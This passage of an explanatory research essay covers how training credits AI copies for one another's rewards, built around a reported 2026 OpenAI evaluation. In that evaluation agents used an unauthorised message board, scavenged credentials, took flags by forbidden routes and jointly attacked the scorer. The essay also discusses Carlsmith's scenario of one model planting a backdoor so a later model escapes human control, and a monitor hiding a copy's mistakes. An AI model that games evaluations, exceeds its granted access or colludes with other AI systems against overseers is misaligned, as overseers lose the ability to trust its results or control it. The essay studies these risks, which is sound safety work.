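| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
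| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so copies of that model were helping to investigate how other copies had cooperated. The investigators found that the classifier often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying, but couldn't rule this out.

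If the labels are roughly right, most agents could have joined to improve their own scores. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of computing budget left also had little else to do. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score might have let others do the work and used what they found. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, although they didn't measure it separately.

Self-interest is a poorer explanation for the experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks. Some could produce information about the scorer only after the agent had submitted its answer, too late for the agent to use it. Others could permanently destroy the agent's target program. Coordinating agents assigned recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents whose budgets had nearly run out.

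Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had obtained their flags by a forbidden route and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget objected that the experiment would forfeit its chance, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt just before submission because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

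The volunteers had more to lose than they thought. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so any agent that knew its flag could have submitted it and passed. But for judging the volunteers' motives, what they thought they had to lose matters more.

Several agents accepted a small expected loss in their own score when the others stood to gain, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic or as obeying the collective. An agent pursuing only its own score would refuse any such loss, however large the gain to the others.

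### Goal, information or score

Copies can act together because they share a goal, information or a score. The two cases differ in which of these the agents shared.

| | C compiler | July 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | One compiler for everyone | A separate task for each agent, with some duplicates |
| Shared information | Through the repository, as intended | Through an unauthorised message board |
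| Score | No individual scores described | Each agent scored on its own task |

A shared score can't explain either the compiler project or the July evaluation. A shared goal and shared information are enough to explain the compiler project. In the July evaluation, each agent was trying to pass its own task, so their goals were similar but not shared. They worked together because shared information let them see that they faced the same obstacle and that one solution would work for all of them.

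The sacrifices suggest that some agents went further and adopted the group's success as their own goal. They may also have been following whichever agent sounded in charge. A quarter of the agents in the table had an assignment from another agent, and many messages on the board read like instructions.

Neither case shows that agents cooperated *because* they were copies. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents called each other "peers", but Wijk and colleagues don't compare how agents treated instances of their own model with how they treated instances of the other. That comparison would need a control like those used in bargaining experiments, such as falsely telling an agent that a request comes from a different model.

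Similar reasoning probably contributed to the near-unanimous participation. Agents with the same weights read the same announcements and reached the same conclusion. One of them acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Once most agents on the board had joined, all the others could make the same argument.

### What earlier training could have taught

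OpenAI describes the July runs as evaluations of what the models could do. Wijk and colleagues mention no training update based on them, and OpenAI halted all training of the research model on 25 July. Even if the July scores had been used in later training, that couldn't have caused what the agents had already done. Their behaviour therefore shows what earlier training had generalised to.

Old messages don't explain it either, because OpenAI had replaced the shared service on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. The new runs began the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents had created another board.

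The earlier training included some opportunity to learn this. OpenAI reports that agents first left each other notes during training runs in May, and that the research model trained while such a board existed. Suppose an agent in one of those runs asked for a missing file, received it and scored higher. Training the agent on its own score would reinforce asking for help and reading the board.

The training would reinforce answering requests much less than making them. A reply raises the score of the agent that asked, while the agent that wrote it gains only if it gets something back before its own run ends. Wijk and colleagues found agents explicitly trading favours, but only rarely. If the training also compared attempts at the same task with each other, as GRPO does, answering would lower the helper's relative score.

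Deliberate training in teamwork is a more promising explanation for the generosity. OpenAI says the research model's training was meant to improve several abilities, including persistence and collaboration among agents. If part of that training gave a team of instances one shared reward, as WideSeek-R1's does, it would have reinforced helping teammates. The model might then have come to help any agent that asked, including agents it was never supposed to encounter. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, so this remains a hypothesis.

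A rough comparison of the two models is consistent with this. The transcripts selected for using the main message board came from 1,074 instances of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of about 700 attackers were instances of the research model, then about 62% of its instances on the board were attackers, compared with about 29% of Sol's. These figures are sensitive to rounding, and the two groups may have had different budgets or run at different times. The gap could also come from the research model's persistence rather than a greater willingness to help.

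### Isolation is an assumption

Developers who run copies in separate sandboxes usually assume that the runs can't affect each other. In July the agents had separate sandboxes but could affect each other through a service that connected them.

Separate runs can safely count as separate episodes only if no channel links them. If one does, a credit weight that was harmless when the runs were isolated can reward sabotage or unwanted help.

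One run can also benefit from another without overlapping in time. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access that OpenAI hadn't intended them to have. A new session in the compiler project benefited from old progress notes in much the same way.

A channel also changes what an evaluation measures. If one agent's discovery lets a hundred others pass, their passes are weak evidence of what each could have done alone. The 90% participation rate also doesn't represent hundreds of independent decisions, because the agents had read the same messages. A different early discovery might have led most of them to do something else.

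Developers can test for leaks before relying on isolation. They can place a different invented fact in each run and search the other runs' transcripts for it. They can also run some tasks alone and compare the pass rates with those from a large batch. The first test finds only channels that agents have used to pass on the invented fact, and the second could miss a channel that rarely affects scores. Clean results from both would still be better evidence of isolation than each agent having its own container.

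## Two definitions of an agent's episode compared

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could change one another's scores, but no known training update credited any agent with another's score. The other agents' scores were inside an agent's episode if the episode is defined by what the agent's actions cause, but apparently outside it if the episode is defined by what the training update counts.

### Stating the definitions

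In a Markov game, copy i takes an action aᵢₜ at each step t, based on hᵢₜ, the history of what it has seen. The state then changes, and every copy j receives a reward rⱼₜ.

Gradient accounting looks at the expected update on one action:

E[ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) × Σ w(i,t; j,u) × rⱼᵤ ]

The sum runs over all copies j and all steps u, so the credit weight w now depends on when a reward occurs as well as which copy receives it. A reward is inside the action's episode if its weight is nonzero.

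Causal influence ignores the update. A reward is inside the episode if copy i could take two actions, x and y, for which

P(rⱼᵤ | hᵢₜ, do(aᵢₜ = x)) ≠ P(rⱼᵤ | hᵢₜ, do(aᵢₜ = y))

Here "do" means that someone sets the action from outside. Later events can respond to the action, but every copy keeps its policy.

Carlsmith's incentivized episode requires both links. In his example, a model acts at time 1, gets gold coins at time 5 as a result, and receives gradients at time 6 that depend on the number of coins. With shared weights, this chain isn't enough, because B's score can change the weights that A uses while reinforcing only what B did. Training reinforces A's documentation only if the chain ends in an update on the same action that began it.

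The definitions come apart in two of the four possible combinations:

| | A's action can change B's reward | A's action can't change B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| **A's update counts B's reward** | Trained incentive | No incentive, only a change in noise |
| **A's update doesn't count B's reward** | No trained incentive | No incentive |

If A's action can't change B's reward, that reward cancels out of the expected update, as a baseline does.

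For a choice between x and y, the first-order incentive is

Σ w(i,t; j,u) × [ E(rⱼᵤ | hᵢₜ, do x) − E(rⱼᵤ | hᵢₜ, do y) ]

or credit weight times causal effect, added up over copies and steps. This formula is a synthesis for comparing the cases, not a published result. It combines the policy-gradient rule with a distinction that Krueger and colleagues draw between incentives that are merely present and those that are revealed or pursued. An incentive is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A positive sum suggests that training reveals the incentive, but a weak learner may still fail to pursue it.

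Training can also discourage an agent from helping another agent whose score is inside its episode. In the repository, writing documentation lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.5. With OpenAI Five's weights at a team spirit of 0.5, A's net incentive to write it is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.01. Training would therefore slowly lead A to stop writing documentation, even though B's score is inside A's episode under both definitions.

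Causal influence can also be too broad when A's action changes the distribution of B's reward but not its average. Suppose A can replace B's certain score of 1 with an even chance of 0 or 2. A plain team return then gives A no reason to prefer either option.

### The cases side by side

The verdicts in the last two columns are about another copy's reward, except in the game against a later self, where they are about the agent's own next reward.

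| Setting | What the update counts | What the action can change | Gradient accounting | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving game, own return | Own return | Both returns | Outside | Inside |
| Giving game, team return | Both returns | Both returns | Inside | Inside |
| GRPO group in separate sandboxes | Own return minus the group's average | Own return | Inside, with a negative weight | Outside |
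| GRPO group in a shared environment | Own return minus the group's average | All returns in the group | Inside, with a negative weight | Inside |
| Game against a later self | Present reward | Present and next reward | Outside | Inside |
| Poker self-play in *SPIRAL* | Own seat's return | Both seats' returns | Outside | Inside |
| Bargaining with summed rewards | Both sides' points | Both sides' points | Inside | Inside |
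| Solver in *Absolute Zero* | Solver's reward | Solver's and proposer's rewards | Outside | Inside |
| OpenAI Five at full team spirit | Team's rewards minus the opponents' | All ten heroes' rewards | Inside | Inside |
| LOLA | Own return after the partner's next update | Both agents' present and later returns | Outside | Inside |
| AlphaStar's exploiters | Result of the current game | Both players' present and later results | Outside | Inside |
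| Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, late in training | Task result | Task result and subagents' success | Outside | Inside |
| WideSeek-R1 | Shared final result | Shared final result | Inside | Inside |
| Deployed bargaining and pricing | Nothing, since there is no update | Both clients' results | Outside | Inside |
| Compiler project and July 2026 evaluation | Nothing, as far as is known | Other instances' results | Outside | Inside |

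In the last two settings, "reward" has to include results that nobody used for training, such as a client's profit.

Causal influence gives "inside" in every row except one, because copies that share an environment can nearly always affect each other. It therefore gives the same answer for both versions of the giving game, although one trains copies to give and the other trains them not to. Gradient accounting gives different answers for the two versions, so it is the better guide to what an update trains copies to do.

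The causal test is still useful as a warning. When it places something inside the episode and the other definition places it outside, a developer could create a new incentive by pooling rewards or adding an outer loop, without changing the environment. In the sandboxed GRPO group, a leak between sandboxes would create the new incentive instead.

As the poker row shows, training can push a copy to change a reward that gradient accounting places outside its episode. A developer who wants to know how copies will treat each other therefore has to look at the whole sum, including effects that happen to be correlated.

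### Where the formula fails

The formula holds every policy fixed, so it leaves out the other agent's learning. In the turn-taking version of the giving game, it includes the −0.5 in LOLA's update but not the 7.5η that comes from B's next update, where η is B's learning rate. The formula works again if the run covers a whole series of games with B's updates in between, as in the experiments by Meulemans and colleagues, because B's learning is then one of the effects of A's action.

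Outer loops are harder to include because they don't update individual actions. In the game against a later self, the formula gives −1/2 for cooperating, but population-based training often produced cooperation. Predicting an outer loop's effect requires separately calculating how an action changes the chance that the loop copies the weights that produced it.

Correlation between copies causes a third kind of failure. The algorithm estimates an action's effect by comparing the average return after that action with the average return after another. This comparison measures the causal effect only if the copy's random choice is independent of everything else that affects the return.

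Suppose the two copies in the simultaneous giving game use the same random seed, so that they always make the same choice. Cooperation then always comes with a return of 2 and defection with a return of 0. At p = 0.5, the own-return push is

0.5 × 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = +0.5

With independent draws it was −0.25. A's gift still lowers A's return by 1, and A still has no influence on B, but own-return training now teaches both copies to cooperate. A developer could accidentally cause this by running copies with identical prompts and the same seed. Replacing "do x" in the formula with "given that the copy did x" gives the right prediction, but the result no longer describes what the action causes. Q-learning's averages were wrong in a similar way.

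### Is the incentivized episode a confused concept?

The only commenter on Carlsmith's discussion of the two kinds of episode argues that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Carlsmith describes it as a period beyond which, by definition, training doesn't directly pressure the model to care about consequences. The commenter replies that we can know by definition only which events cause the updates, not which concerns the updates produce. The commenter would prefer the term "incentivizing episode", since the episode does the incentivizing and may incentivize more than concern for the episode itself.

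To illustrate this, the commenter imagines developers with excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings, who reward the patterns that amount to caring about events after some time t. This training directly targets concern for what happens after t, even though nothing after t affects the updates. Less contrived rewards could have the same effect without anyone noticing. According to the commenter, the effect depends on how reliably a goal goes along with high reward, just as keeping x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two someone means to control.

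Carlsmith concedes part of this. He writes that a longer-term goal could earn more reward than a short-term one if it is simpler and so frees up capacity for the task, or if the developers reward actions that seem likely to increase long-term profit. In such cases he finds it natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal "beyond-episode", because it concerns events that don't affect the gradients, and he admits that a precise definition could be tricky.

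Carlsmith also discusses a supervisor who predicts consequences. If she foresees at time 2 how many coins an action will yield at time 5, she can apply the right gradient at time 3. With perfect foresight, the updates would be the same as if she had waited. Carlsmith's definition counts only consequences that have already happened, but he notes that training on predictions could teach a model to plan far ahead even with short episodes.

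The same thing can happen between copies. Suppose a reviewer expects A's documentation to help B and adds 0.3 to A's score for it. A now gains a net 0.2 by writing it, although B's actual score still has no weight in A's update. The formula predicts this behaviour correctly, because the reviewer's points are part of A's own reward. But the developer could infer very little about how A treats B from knowing that B's score is "outside".

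The commenter is right that a definition can't rule out a goal, but the commenter's working assumption that the episode is all of training discards useful information. When an agent can give +10 to the next day's agent, the gift affects later rewards and updates within the training period, yet plain policy gradients don't reinforce it. A narrower boundary explains why, as long as it describes what the updates credit and leaves the model's goals open. The commenter concedes that the practical difference may be slight if it only changes "this can't happen" to "this should be rare". Carlsmith warns readers against taking comfort from the word "episode" and recommends experiments and a close look at the training process.

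### What causal diagrams can settle

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decisions, its utilities (the quantities it tries to raise) and everything else, and arrows for causal influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses such graphs to find which parts of its environment an agent could have an incentive to control. For a single decision, the criterion is that the graph contains a path of arrows from the decision through that part to a utility.

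In a diagram of the repository, arrows lead from A's decision to the documentation and on to B's score. If A's only utility is its own score, and B's score doesn't affect A's, then A has no incentive to control B's score. If the developer adds up the scores, B's score becomes a utility too, and A does have that incentive. The diagram can therefore represent both definitions, because its arrows show what A can cause and its utilities show what the training counts. Everitt and colleagues point out that different training methods can lead to different diagrams, so a developer can't draw one from the environment alone.

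These graphs have a single decision-maker. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends them to several agents who respond to each other. Its "mechanised" games add a node for the rule behind each decision, and arrows to show how one agent's rule depends on another's. The modeller also specifies how agents choose their rules, for instance by always playing a best response. The framework can cover shared weights if the modeller specifies that B's rule is always the same as A's.

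The question "What does A gain by cooperating?" therefore has two answers in the giving game. Setting A's *action* to "cooperate" lowers A's return by 1, because B's rule stays the same. Changing A's *rule* from "always defect" to "always cooperate" raises A's return by 2, because it also changes B's rule. The own-return estimator corresponds to the first answer and the total derivative to the second.

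Hammond and colleagues can also ask whether an intervention would raise an agent's payoff in every Nash equilibrium, which matters when a game has several. Their framework is less suited to showing how training reaches an equilibrium, because it models agents that choose their rules rationally. They contrast it with "settable systems", an older approach that represents the optimisation procedure itself. Modelling LOLA's learning steps or an outer loop would probably require that kind of detail.

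A developer may also be unsure which arrows exist, as OpenAI was when it assumed its agents were isolated. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a "causal Bayesian game" to represent uncertainty about the causal structure. A developer could use one to work out how strong an incentive would be given, say, a 5% chance of a channel between runs, but would still need tests to find the channel.

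### Cutting a path out of the objective

Causal diagrams can also help to remove an incentive. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) consider "delicate" parts of an environment, which are easy for an agent to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. They train the agent on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate these effects, the developer works out how the delicate part would have changed after some default action, then scores the agent's actual choice as if the delicate part had changed that way.

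In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. With a path-specific objective, the agent's score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way.

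This could remove the incentive for sabotage among parallel attempts. Suppose A's advantage is its own score minus B's. If A breaks B's build, B's score falls from 1 to 0 and A's advantage rises by 1. If the developer instead subtracts the score B would have earned without A's interference, A gains nothing from breaking the build, because doing so doesn't change the subtracted score. This holds even though the credit weight is still −1.

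When a monitor shares a reward with the copy it watches, the developer could also calculate that reward as if reports had no effect on finished tasks. Reporting the copy would then no longer lower the monitor's reward, but the developer would still need to give the monitor some positive reward for accurate reports.

The method requires knowing what would have happened. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally can't identify effects along chosen paths beyond a single time step, so a developer needs a simulator or further assumptions. For copies working in a repository, re-running B without A's changes may be good enough, but such a re-run isn't possible in a live market.

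Removing an incentive also doesn't remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. The method slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping reduced drift at first, but later increased it by making the recommendations more accurate. Similarly, copy A could carelessly damage copy B's work even if it gained nothing from the damage.

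### "My reward" and "this model's reward"

Two copies with the same weights can pursue different outcomes. If each copy's goal is to raise its own reward, they can be rivals, like two chess players who both want to win. They are on the same side if their goal is to raise the reward of every copy of the model. Neither definition of an episode determines which goal a model learns, because both goals often earn the same reward in training.

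The table compares three goals for a model that can tell whether its partner is a copy. As before, documentation lowers A's score by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.5.

| Training | "My reward" | "Every copy's reward" | "The reward of everyone present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sandboxes, own scores | Full reward | Full reward | Full reward |
| Shared repository, own scores, partner is a copy | Full reward | Loses 0.1 | Loses 0.1 |
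| Shared repository, own scores, partner is another model | Full reward | Full reward | Loses 0.1 |
| Shared repository, summed scores, either kind of partner | Full reward | Full reward | Full reward |

With summed scores, A's own reward includes its partner's score, so all three goals lead A to write the documentation and training can't separate them. Adding partners with different weights doesn't change this, because the sum includes their scores too. Training can separate the goals only if helping sometimes lowers the helper's own reward. If the partner is a copy, such training favours "my reward" over the other two goals. If the partner is another model, the training counts only against the goal of helping everyone.

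The difference could matter a great deal in deployment. A model that wants every copy to do well might hide the mistakes of a copy it is monitoring, or bargain less hard against a copy that represents the other side in a negotiation.

Carlsmith asks more generally how a model could come to have goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. Such goals might arise naturally in training, or training might create them because they motivate the model to score well. Elsewhere in *Scheming AIs*, he considers why an AI with such goals might work to benefit other AIs. He imagines a model, GPT-6, that could plant a backdoor in code to help a later model, GPT-8, escape human control.

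GPT-6 might do this as part of a deal, expecting GPT-8 to share power afterwards. But GPT-8 may not exist yet, and it could ignore the deal once it has escaped. Some writers think advanced AIs would solve this problem by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously but thinks these writers are too quick to assume such cooperation will be feasible.

A deal is unnecessary if the two models want the same thing. GPT-6 and GPT-8 might have similar values because their designs and training data are similar, and GPT-6 could then advance its own goals by helping GPT-8. Carlsmith finds this one of the more worrying possibilities. The argument looks even stronger for copies with identical weights, but it works only if the shared goal doesn't refer to the copy itself. If GPT-6 and GPT-8 each wanted only their own reward, the similarity of their goals would give GPT-6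 no reason to help.

Carlsmith also considers AIs with a basic loyalty to AIs as a group, and AIs that value the survival of whatever they regard as "me", even if training later changes its goals. He finds both speculative because they require a rather specific kind of goal. He suggests the second could arise if an AI's weights change during an episode, since the AI may then learn to cooperate with its own later versions, and that habit might extend further.

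For a model that runs as many instances, "me" could mean one running process, every process with the same weights, or later versions as well. A developer can't tell from the credit weights which meaning applies. Training favours one meaning over another only when it includes situations where the meanings lead to different rewards.
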